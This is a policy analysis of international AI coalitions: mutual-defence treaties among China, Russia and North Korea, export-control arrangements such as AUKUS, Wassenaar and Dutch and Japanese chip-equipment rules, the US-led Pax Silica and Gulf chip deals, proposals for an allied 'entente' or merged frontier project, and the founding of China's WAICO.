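WTO rules generally restrict export bans, but they exempt measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security. The WTO has lacked a working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States tightened them again in 2023 and 2024.

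### Treaties among China, Russia and North Korea

China and Russia have no duty to defend each other. If either believes that it faces aggression, Article 9 of their *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (2001) requires the two to "immediately hold contacts and consultations" (English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Article 5 commits Russia to oppose Taiwanese independence, but not to help China take the island. Article 16 lists information technology and "military know-how" among many fields for cooperation "on the basis of mutual benefit", so either side can decline a project that does not benefit it.

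Two other clauses could matter more in a dispute over AI. In Article 8, China and Russia each promise not to join an alliance or bloc that compromises the other's security, which would make it hard for Russia to join a denial coalition against China. In Article 2, they promise not to use economic pressure against each other. If China cut off Russia's supply of chips to win a concession, it would break the treaty, but Russia would have no court in which to bring a case.

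The treaty is still in force. After an initial 20-year term, it now renews automatically every five years unless one party gives written notice a year before the term ends. *No change in course* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed to the latest five-year extension in Beijing in May 2026. Their statement, translated in Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026), describes the relationship as one of "non-alliance", but OSW calls it a de facto alliance. Chatham House's *China and Russia’s strategic duo endures* (2026) describes a looser partnership of shared interests in which neither side will fully subordinate its own, and this description fits the evidence on technology better.

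At the May summit the Russian and Chinese leaders promised to work together on military uses of AI and to coordinate their positions on AI in international organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026). They also plan to explore a mechanism for cooperating on software and to promote open-source technology in key industries, but these are all statements of intent. Of the 42 sectoral and business agreements signed at the summit, OSW counts nine between educational institutions and seven between media organisations, and describes the rest as memoranda or protocols of intent. It found only one concrete economic project, a second railway line at a border crossing. Russia left without the contract it wanted most, for a new gas pipeline, and OSW suspects that China is drawing out the talks to strengthen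 its bargaining position. Russia should expect no easier terms for compute, because it has neither a leading AI developer nor a leading chipmaker and so has little to offer China in AI.

North Korea has much stronger promises on paper. Its 1961 treaty with China requires each country to immediately give the other "military and other assistance by all means at its disposal" if the other is attacked and at war (*Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance*, 1961, translation in "The World and Japan" Database). Hiru News (2026) describes it as China's only binding defence pact and reports that the two countries last renewed it in 2021. The treaty needs no renewal, because Article VII keeps it in force until both parties agree to amend or end it. China therefore cannot leave by giving notice, as a NATO member can.

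Russia's 2024 treaty with North Korea has nearly the same defence clause. The Stimson Center traces the wording to a 1961 Soviet treaty, with a reference to the United Nations Charter added. Assistance must also comply with each country's own laws, which could give either side an excuse not to help. According to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea Treaty of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership takes effect* (2024), the treaty entered into force on 4 December 2024. Either side can end it with a year's notice.

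The Russia-North Korea strategic agreement is the only one of the seven defence and friendship treaties discussed here that mentions artificial intelligence. In the unofficial translation in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024), the parties "actively encourage" joint research in fields including space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy and AI, but this does not oblige Russia to hand over anything.

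In Article 16 of their treaty, Russia and North Korea promise not to join other countries' sanctions against each other, to make practical efforts to reduce the effect of such sanctions, and to limit the spread of information that could help others impose them. If restricted chips reached North Korea through a Russian trading company, Russia could cite this clause to justify withholding the customs records, which are the kind of evidence denial coalitions depend on.

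UN sanctions limit what Russia and China may do for North Korea. In 2016 and 2017 both countries voted for Security Council resolutions that suspended most scientific cooperation with North Korean state bodies and banned sales of machinery and electrical equipment to the country. Obligations under the UN Charter override other treaties, so a shipment of AI chips to Pyongyang would be illegal even if the friendship treaties encouraged it. Enforcement depends on detecting such shipments, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored these sanctions.

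### Sharing and withholding technology

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in 2021. Pillar I supplies Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and is governed by binding treaties. Pillar II covers other military technology, including AI, autonomous systems, quantum technology and cyber, and is set out in joint statements. The binding rules for Pillar II are in national export law. Since September 2024, the US State Department has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange many military goods and designs without individual licences, apart from a list of excluded technologies. Australia changed its own law to match and made it a crime to pass controlled technology to citizens of countries outside AUKUS without a permit.

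The exemption permits sharing but does not require it. In 2023 the three countries flew drones together in a British trial, exchanging AI models and retraining them in flight. These were small models for finding military targets, which the defence ministries could share on their own authority. The ministries have no similar authority over a commercial frontier model.

The Five Eyes arrangement comes closer to a duty to share, because its partners exchange intercepts by default. Its members have since begun cooperating on AI too, and in 2024 they issued joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. If one agency learned from an intercept that a foreign service had stolen an American model, it would normally tell the others. However, the arrangement covers the intelligence that agencies gather, not the models that companies build. Partners can also withhold intelligence. CNN reported in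 November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal, though the US Secretary of State called the story false.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, still coordinates export controls. Its 42 members keep shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods, including some chip-making tools and powerful computers. They can change the lists only by consensus, but each member decides for itself what to license. CoCom's consensus rule also let a member veto another's sale, whereas a Wassenaar member can sell what another has refused to sell, and for the most sensitive goods it need only report the sale afterwards.

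Russia has belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement since the start, while China and Taiwan are not members. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to block many additions to the control lists. Other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls separately. In September 2024 the United States did this for quantum computers and for tools used to make the newest types of transistor, and it dropped the licence requirement for exporting them to countries with equivalent rules. These countries form a small coalition within Wassenaar, based on matching national laws that Russia cannot veto.

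The Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with Washington on controlling exports of chip-making equipment in January 2023 but never published it. In July Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment, with easier terms for 42 friendly countries and regions. The Netherlands followed in September with controls on ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation below its best. Neither set of rules names China. The Dutch rules use a clause of EU law that lets a member state restrict exports for reasons of public security, so the Netherlands did not need the approval of the other 26 members.

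Export controls legally bind companies, and each government can change its own controls without breaking a treaty, but in practice it is not free to do so. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing rules to two older ASML machines because they contained American parts. A year later the Netherlands gained control over these licensing decisions by adopting the restriction the United States wanted. It added the machines to its own control list, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government for licences instead of the US government.

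### Technology deals and AI-specific agreements

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in late October. The deals create no legal obligations. They cover joint research, AI standards, data centres and fields such as quantum computing and nuclear power. US technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the British deal, but those commitments were the companies' own, and neither government promised Britain any amount of compute.

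The British memorandum was also conditional on progress towards a wider trade agreement between the two countries. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal because it was dissatisfied with the trade talks, in which it wanted concessions on food standards and Britain's digital services tax, neither of which concerns AI. Britain had no legal remedy because the United States had broken no obligation. Britain lost less than it did in 1946, but the episode similarly shows allies that a leader offering technology as part of a larger bargain can withdraw it over any other part.

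The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a legally binding treaty, but only for states that ratify it. Its parties must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. Those exclusions cover most of what states would form an AI coalition to do. The United States signed under President Biden, as did Britain and the European Union. They could sign partly because the convention requires so little of them in these areas.

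Government institutes that test AI models have a network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The members have no legal duties to one another. In their first joint exercise they tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, so that nobody needed access to a company's secrets. Their work could still matter to a restraint pact, because inspectors from different countries would first have to agree on how to measure what a model can do.

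| Agreement and parties | Legal force | AI content | Exit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty (32 states) | Binding | None | One year's notice | Members judge for themselves |
| US treaties with Japan, South Korea, and Australia and New Zealand | Binding | None | One year's notice | Members judge for themselves |
| China-Russia treaty, 2001 | Binding, but only to consult if threatened | Information technology, in general terms | Notice a year before a five-year term ends | None |
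| China-North Korea treaty, 1961 | Binding, including military assistance | None by name; "technical aid" | Only by mutual agreement | None |
| Russia-North Korea treaty, 2024 | Binding, including military assistance | Encourages joint research | One year's notice | None |
| AUKUS Pillar II (Australia, UK, US) | Joint statements and national export laws | Military AI and autonomy | At will | National criminal law |
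| Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US) | Intelligence arrangement, not a treaty | Security guidance; intelligence about AI | At will | Partners can withhold |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (42 states, including Russia) | Not binding | Some chip-making tools and computers | At will | National licensing |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | National law, binding on exporters | Chip-making equipment | Each government can amend its rules | Licence refusals and penalties |
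| Technology Prosperity Deals (US with UK, Japan and South Korea) | Not binding | Research, standards, data centres | At will | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding on states that ratify | Human rights safeguards | About three months' notice | Reports to a conference of the parties |
| Network of AI institutes (ten founding members) | Not binding | Shared testing methods | At will | None |

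### Whether anyone has to share models or compute

None of these agreements obliges a state to share a frontier model or compute with another. The broadest promise is Article V of the 1961 treaty between China and North Korea, which commits each party to "every possible economic and technical aid". North Korea could argue that this includes access to Chinese data centres, but the aid is for "socialist construction", China would decide what was possible, and Security Council sanctions rule out most of it.

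War might oblige some states to help an ally with AI. If North Korea were attacked, China's commitment to help with "all means at its disposal" could include its military AI systems, and the same words would apply to Russia. NATO members could choose to help an ally with AI under Article 5, but "such action as it deems necessary" lets each member decide what help to give. The strongest wording on assistance therefore protects North Korea, which has the least AI of its own, while America's richest and most capable allies have weaker wording.

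OpenAI and Anthropic own their models, so the US government could keep a promise to share the best of them with an ally only by buying access or using legal powers over the company. The government controls export permission more directly. A treaty could oblige it to keep granting that permission to an ally, but no current treaty does. An ally that wants more than goodwill would need both a treaty clause to that effect and a contract with the company.

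### What can be inferred from a text

Existing agreements are good evidence of who is likely to work with whom, because governments find it easier to extend an arrangement than to create one. Britain and the United States both take part in NATO, AUKUS, Five Eyes, Wassenaar and the institute network, and both have signed the Council of Europe's convention and a Technology Prosperity Deal. They already have security clearances, secure communications and export exemptions in place. The McMahon Act made nuclear sharing a crime in 1946, but today a British and an American defence laboratory could begin many joint AI projects without a new law. Taiwan takes part in none of the agreements in the table, so any arrangement that depends on its factories has to use informal contacts, company contracts or American law.

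Treaty texts are much weaker evidence of what a government will do when keeping a promise goes against its interests than of what it has promised. In its 1961 treaty with North Korea, China promised not to take part in "any action or measure directed against" the country, yet it repeatedly voted for sanctions when North Korea tested nuclear weapons. Even a complete set of defence texts would not improve forecasts much, because allies have honoured only about two thirds of the alliances tested by war.

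Governments also act before a treaty obliges them to. North Korean troops arrived in Russia in October 2024 to fight Ukraine, about six weeks before the treaty between the two countries took effect. Both governments later justified the deployment by the treaty's defence clause, but the clause cannot have compelled North Korea to send the troops. Russia needed soldiers that autumn, and North Korea wanted what Russia could give in return. North Korea's party newspaper now calls the treaty an "essential legal weapon", according to *North Korea Calls Russia Treaty an "Essential Legal Weapon" Amid Global Instability* (Kim, 2026).

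## The coalition led by the United States

The United States has built its AI coalition almost entirely without treaties. Its main tool is the export licence, which it can grant or refuse on its own, and in December 2025 it added a non-binding joint declaration. President Biden chose partners mainly by how much he trusted them, while President Trump has given more weight to what they can contribute. But Trump's officials have kept more of Biden's approach than they suggest in their speeches.

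### From trusted tiers to useful partners

In March 2022 the Biden administration proposed that the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan form a group of chip-making economies, which the press named Chip 4. The four designed and made nearly all advanced chips, though they relied on Dutch machines to make them. South Korea hesitated because China and Hong Kong bought about 60 per cent of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix both ran large factories in China. Senior officials from the four did not hold their first meeting, by video, until February 2023. Chip 4 produced no common export policy, and Washington got the controls it wanted on chip-making tools by negotiating separately with the Netherlands and Japan.

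In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, were in the first tier and could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes were in the third and could buy none. Every other country was in the middle tier and could buy roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, or more if it accepted American security conditions. A cloud company could get general permission to build data centres abroad if it kept at least three quarters of its computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

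The middle tier included several countries that Washington otherwise treated as partners. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The public ranking gave middle-tier countries a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. It also didn't take into account the money or electricity a country could contribute.

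In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It formally did so only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In that document, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, notes that the rule "has never been enforced".

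Trump's alternative began with the American AI Export Program, which he created by executive order in July 2025. So far the programme treats partners mostly as customers. Some companies had recommended letting trusted foreign vendors join the American groups that sell AI packages under it, but the Atlantic Council finds that these vendors appear to be ineligible. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced a "National Champions Initiative" to bring in partner countries' companies, but the Commerce Department's guidance a month later did not mention it.

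Pax Silica, which the State Department runs, treats partner countries more as suppliers and investors. Japan and South Korea bring chip manufacturing, Australia supplies minerals, Israel and Britain contribute chip design, and the UAE and Qatar provide energy and capital. India, which the diffusion rule had put in the middle tier, brings engineers and some mineral processing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this a "volte-face" from the diffusion rule, and noted in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements "yet".

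### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025. The text accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The declaration is about a page and a half long and covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to frontier models. The signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "intend", but they commit to very little. On access to technology, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", but the text does not define a trusted partner. It sets up no secretariat, budget, voting system or procedure for disputes.

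The declaration does not name China, and its language on denying access to technology is weak. Members "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, so each keeps its own policy. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against practices such as dumping. The Dutch or Japanese government could relax its controls on chip-making tools without contradicting the declaration.

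Because the declaration created no new policy, the Elcano Royal Institute sees it mainly as a signal of which countries rank as allies and which as clients. In its view, allies are part of the supply chain and would have priority in a crisis, while clients can buy chips and models on terms that Washington sets. This is plausibly what the State Department wants members to believe, but nothing in the declaration obliges the United States to give a member priority.

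Membership grew quickly. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, India in February, and Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway during the spring. A second summit in June brought in a large group that included Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, which also belongs to the Chinese-led organisation WAICO. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, published by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August, while the American magazine Mother Jones counted 24 in September. Riker's reason for keeping coalitions small does not apply here, because the declaration distributes nothing and existing members therefore lose nothing when others sign.

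The projects are more concrete than the declaration, though still small. In March 2026 the State Department announced a $250 million fund, less than a thousandth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The department hopes to draw in much larger sums through an investor consortium, and at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on another scheme, Pax Pass, which would give members' AI goods faster processing when shipped through Panama.

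The largest project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines, near reserves of nickel, cobalt and copper. According to Mother Jones, companies there would pay no tax for up to seven years and reduced taxes for up to 20 more. They could lease land for 99 years and have up to 90 per cent of their staff work remotely. In this case the ally makes the side payment, which goes to foreign investors in the hope of creating jobs. In May 2026 a Philippine official said that Washington had asked for American law to apply in the zone and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity. The zone has since drawn large protests.

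The coalition is weakest in minerals. The Atlantic Council points out that Australia and India cannot supply everything the members need, and many countries that could were outside the group at the time. The Council recommends a fund for refining minerals in the countries that mine them. Chile and Argentina have since joined, which helps with ore but does little about refining, where China's share is largest.

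At the June summit, the State Department also collected signatures for a separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement. Thirty-five countries signed it, ten more than had signed the declaration by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg said that governments should see AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Washington can cite the signatories when it opposes international limits on AI, but they form only a weak coalition, because signing does not require a country to supply or withhold anything.

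### Taiwan and Europe at the edges

Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest and has not signed the declaration. The Atlantic Council lists it as a "nonsignatory partner". Most of the signatories do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and adding it as a signatory would have provoked China for little practical gain. Washington deals with Taiwan directly instead. In January 2026 the two agreed on a trade deal under which Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, a thousand times the size of the Pax Silica fund.

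The deal makes the American chip supply safer, but it could reduce Taiwan's leverage. Each advanced factory that TSMC opens in Arizona shortens the time the United States would need to replace those in Taiwan. Taiwan has good reason to agree because it depends on American arms and hopes for American help in a war. It can also keep TSMC's newest processes at home as long as the company's Taiwanese plants stay ahead of its foreign ones.

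Sources disagree on whether the Netherlands belongs to the group. The Elcano Royal Institute described it as a formal member, the Atlantic Council wrote that it had chosen not to sign despite repeated American requests, and The National listed it among the members in June. The Dutch have little to gain by signing, since their chokepoint in the chip supply chain already gets them Washington's attention. Signing could also hurt them if it strengthens American demands for tighter controls on ASML, which worried Dutch officials and industry in mid-2026.

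The European Union was also a guest at first. The Elcano Royal Institute linked this to an American strategy of dealing with European countries one by one. France initially opposed EU entry, and other critics feared that joining would reduce Europe's freedom over export controls and chip policy. The Commission still signed for the EU in June 2026. Germany, Greece, Portugal and later Italy also signed individually, but France did not.

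The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration shortly after adopting a package on "technological sovereignty" that included a second Chips Act, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Commission presents the two as complementary, but they can also be read as a hedge against the United States, since the EU has joined an American supply network while trying to depend less on it.

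The coalition has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which each member has closer ties to the United States than to the other members. The Pax Silica declaration does not entitle Japan to Dutch chipmaking machines or Germany to Emirati capital. The two most important chokepoints, in Taiwan and the Netherlands, depend on bilateral bargains that the declaration did not create and could not replace.

### Chips for the Gulf

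The Gulf deals are the clearest case of the United States choosing partners for their resources. Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, the same week that his administration dropped the diffusion rule. In Abu Dhabi he announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and OpenAI and its partners are to use the first gigawatt. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual GDP.

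Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, during the same visit, with a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. But the licences arrived slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for Humain and G42. For G42, this was about a third of the yearly share that Reuters had reported. Saudi Arabia got its allocation without joining Pax Silica, and the UAE got its own two months before it joined, so signing the declaration was not a condition for getting chips.

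Washington also asked the UAE to distance itself from China. G42 had removed Chinese equipment from its data centres before the deals, and the Elcano Royal Institute describes a wider Emirati move away from China in return for "a seat at the table". But the institute also names the UAE as a route for smuggled chips, and the Carnegie Endowment cites American concern that the country still works with China on AI. The United States is relying on the prospect of future licences to keep the UAE on its side, so it may have been slow to approve them on purpose.

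The Gulf states' bargaining position is weaker than the sums suggest. They offer electricity and capital, which other countries also have. Their electricity is valuable now because American companies have chips they cannot connect to the grid at home, but that advantage shrinks as those companies build power plants. If the reported terms hold, American companies would also control four fifths of the chips in the Emirates. The region is also exposed to war. The National reported that the war with Iran stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026, and Helberg himself spoke of cables and ports becoming "the battlefield".

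### Two plans for using a lead

American policy so far includes little about what the coalition should do with its lead. Mother Jones quotes Helberg as wanting an advantage "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", but the quote doesn't explain how the coalition should use that advantage. Two proposals written in 2024 cover this in more detail.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported its aims. As more countries accepted, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they too were better off if they stopped competing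 and accepted the benefits. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

Pax Silica, like the entente, focuses on supply chains, but it admits monarchies such as Qatar and the UAE. Washington also departed from the entente in December 2025, the month of the declaration, when it let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute explains this as a "moving gap", in which China may buy chips that a newer generation has overtaken, and the revenue helps pay for the next one. The gap that Washington tries to keep has shrunk from four or five years early in Biden's term to between six and 18 months.

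The institute suspects that the decision was really a concession to Nvidia. Whatever the motive, it makes it harder for the United States to ask its allies to withhold technology from China. The Dutch government can see that ASML had to give up sales of its advanced machines to China while an American company makes similar sales.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes the second plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He would gradually merge frontier development into one public-private project of the United States and its allies, whereas Amodei leaves it to competing companies. The governments would agree on a pilot and increase their investment if it worked. They would then add the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and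 countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

Belfield's plan relies on frontier training needing enormous, visible data centres. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did, with tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power. Few companies could pay for a data centre that size, and it would be hard to hide from inspectors. He accepts that the plan loses much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread over many sites make such data centres unnecessary. Security is another difficulty, because when he wrote, no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone a foreign intelligence service. A shared project would need protection against both in every country that held a copy of the model.

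Critics object that a bloc formed to win the AI race will speed it up. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made this argument against Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so the entente would be racing towards something it could not use. He also thinks China would see the attempt as a bid for domination and speed up. He wants the United States and China to set binding safety standards at home, for their own protection, and then press other countries to adopt them.

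Amodei replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if democracies deny China chips for a few years, they will have time to build AI more carefully and still finish first. On this view, no American company or government would dare to slow down without a lead.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of each argument. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be more cautious if its lead is bigger, but less cautious if enmity between the teams is greater. If a bloc's lead and the enmity both doubled, it would be as careless as before, so Amodei's plan works only if denying the rival key resources increases the lead proportionally more than it increases enmity.

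The bloc's lead over China is also longer than any one company's lead over its American competitors. Chinese models trailed by four to eight months in mid-2026, but the leading American developers often release comparable models within weeks of one another. A company that paused for six months would fall behind its American competitors long before a Chinese one caught up. The bloc can therefore use its lead to slow down only if its developers do so together. Belfield's merger would achieve this by leaving only one project, but Amodei's original entente had no mechanism for it.

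Amodei has since begun to fill that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and called for coordination within the industry and between countries. Mother Jones contrasts this with Trump's insistence at the United Nations that there was no reason to rein in AI, although Trump has also agreed to talks with China on the subject. A lead may make caution possible, but the US government shows little sign of wanting to use its lead that way.

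### Two tests of the leader in 2026

Allies' decisions will depend partly on whether the United States keeps supplying them. It gave them two pieces of evidence in 2026.

The first came in June. According to The National, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for "any foreign national", including those living in the United States. Anthropic said the department had cited a risk that someone could compromise the models. In practice, American users lost access too. The order, as quoted, made no exception for allies.

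Anthropic gave that account of the reasons while it was in a separate dispute with the White House. It had refused to remove protections from its technology, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using it. But the State Department did not dispute the restrictions. Its representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was based on this understanding. Helberg said that managing releases carefully protected friends and partners from attack. He has a point, since a compromised model could harm allies as much as Americans. But foreign users lost access in the same month that 35 governments signed a statement about the opportunities of AI, and membership in Pax Silica did not protect countries from losing it.

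The second test was the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been renting them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes. Earlier export rules covered chip shipments but not rentals. Suspicion had centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, which spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China.

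The new rule has a worldwide part and a part aimed at particular countries. The worldwide part requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 such chips. That is far too few to train a frontier model, so the rule also covers fairly modest rentals. If the data centre refuses to identify its customers, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

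The country-specific part requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. Singapore was one of the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica, but it faces the same requirement as Malaysia, which never joined. An earlier press report also listed Norway, another signatory, but the final text does not name it.

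Other signatories also face restrictions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chips for the UAE need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part. The rule also makes it harder for factories to ship advanced chips for designers who lack American approval. Designers from most close allies and from Taiwan can qualify as "authorized", but those from Israel cannot. The table leaves out the rule on serving Chinese customers, which applies worldwide.

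| Partner | Tier in the 2025 diffusion rule | Pax Silica | Country-specific treatment in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, UK | First | Founding signatories | No new licence for chip imports |
| Taiwan | First | Non-signing partner | No new licence for chip imports; its designers can qualify |
| India | Middle | Joined February 2026 | No new licence for chip imports |
| Singapore | Middle | Founding signatory | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
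| Israel | Middle | Founding signatory | Its designers cannot qualify as "authorized" |
| UAE | Middle | Joined January 2026 | Licence, except among preapproved companies |
| Malaysia | Middle | Not a member | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |

All the countries that the new rule singles out had been in the diffusion rule's middle tier, so the regulation that abolished the tiers brought back some of their effects. Membership of Pax Silica made no visible difference to how a country was treated, but the older export-control categories still did. India's treatment does not fully fit this pattern. The government can change the list, and the Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export-control status.

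The two events are different kinds of evidence about American reliability. In June the government cut off all foreigners at once, which is close to what Snyder meant by abandonment. In November it published a rule with its reasons, invited comments and offered licences, and it gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get one. A coalition that denies technology to a rival has to stop its own members from passing it on, so a loyal member might welcome the November rule. In the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule for helping to protect the American lead.

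The way officials made the rule is less reassuring. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The statement does not mention the State Department, which recruits the members of Pax Silica. An ally may therefore negotiate with one department while another decides what the ally can buy.

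The rule may also not last in its current form. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its authority, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend that authority. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both.

Singapore was reviewing the measure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singaporean companies can apply for licences or, more easily, rent computing from an American-owned data centre in Singapore, whose owner is exempt from needing a licence for its chips. After June, Singapore had more reason to want computing power under its own control, but since November that has been harder to get than computing power owned by an American company.

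## The coalition led by China

China's AI coalition has a founding treaty, unlike the American one, but controls much less of what AI developers need. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai and has 38 founding members, most of them developing countries. China also wins partners outside the organisation by publishing its models, financing infrastructure and training people.

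### The founding of WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

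RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists 12 Asian signatories, including China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and ten African ones, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. The Latin American signatories are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, and the European ones are Russia, Belarus and Serbia. No G7 country signed, and neither did India. Many governments attended the conference without joining. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations there.

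Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They brought the number of signatories to 37. China's foreign ministry referred to 38 founding members in November.

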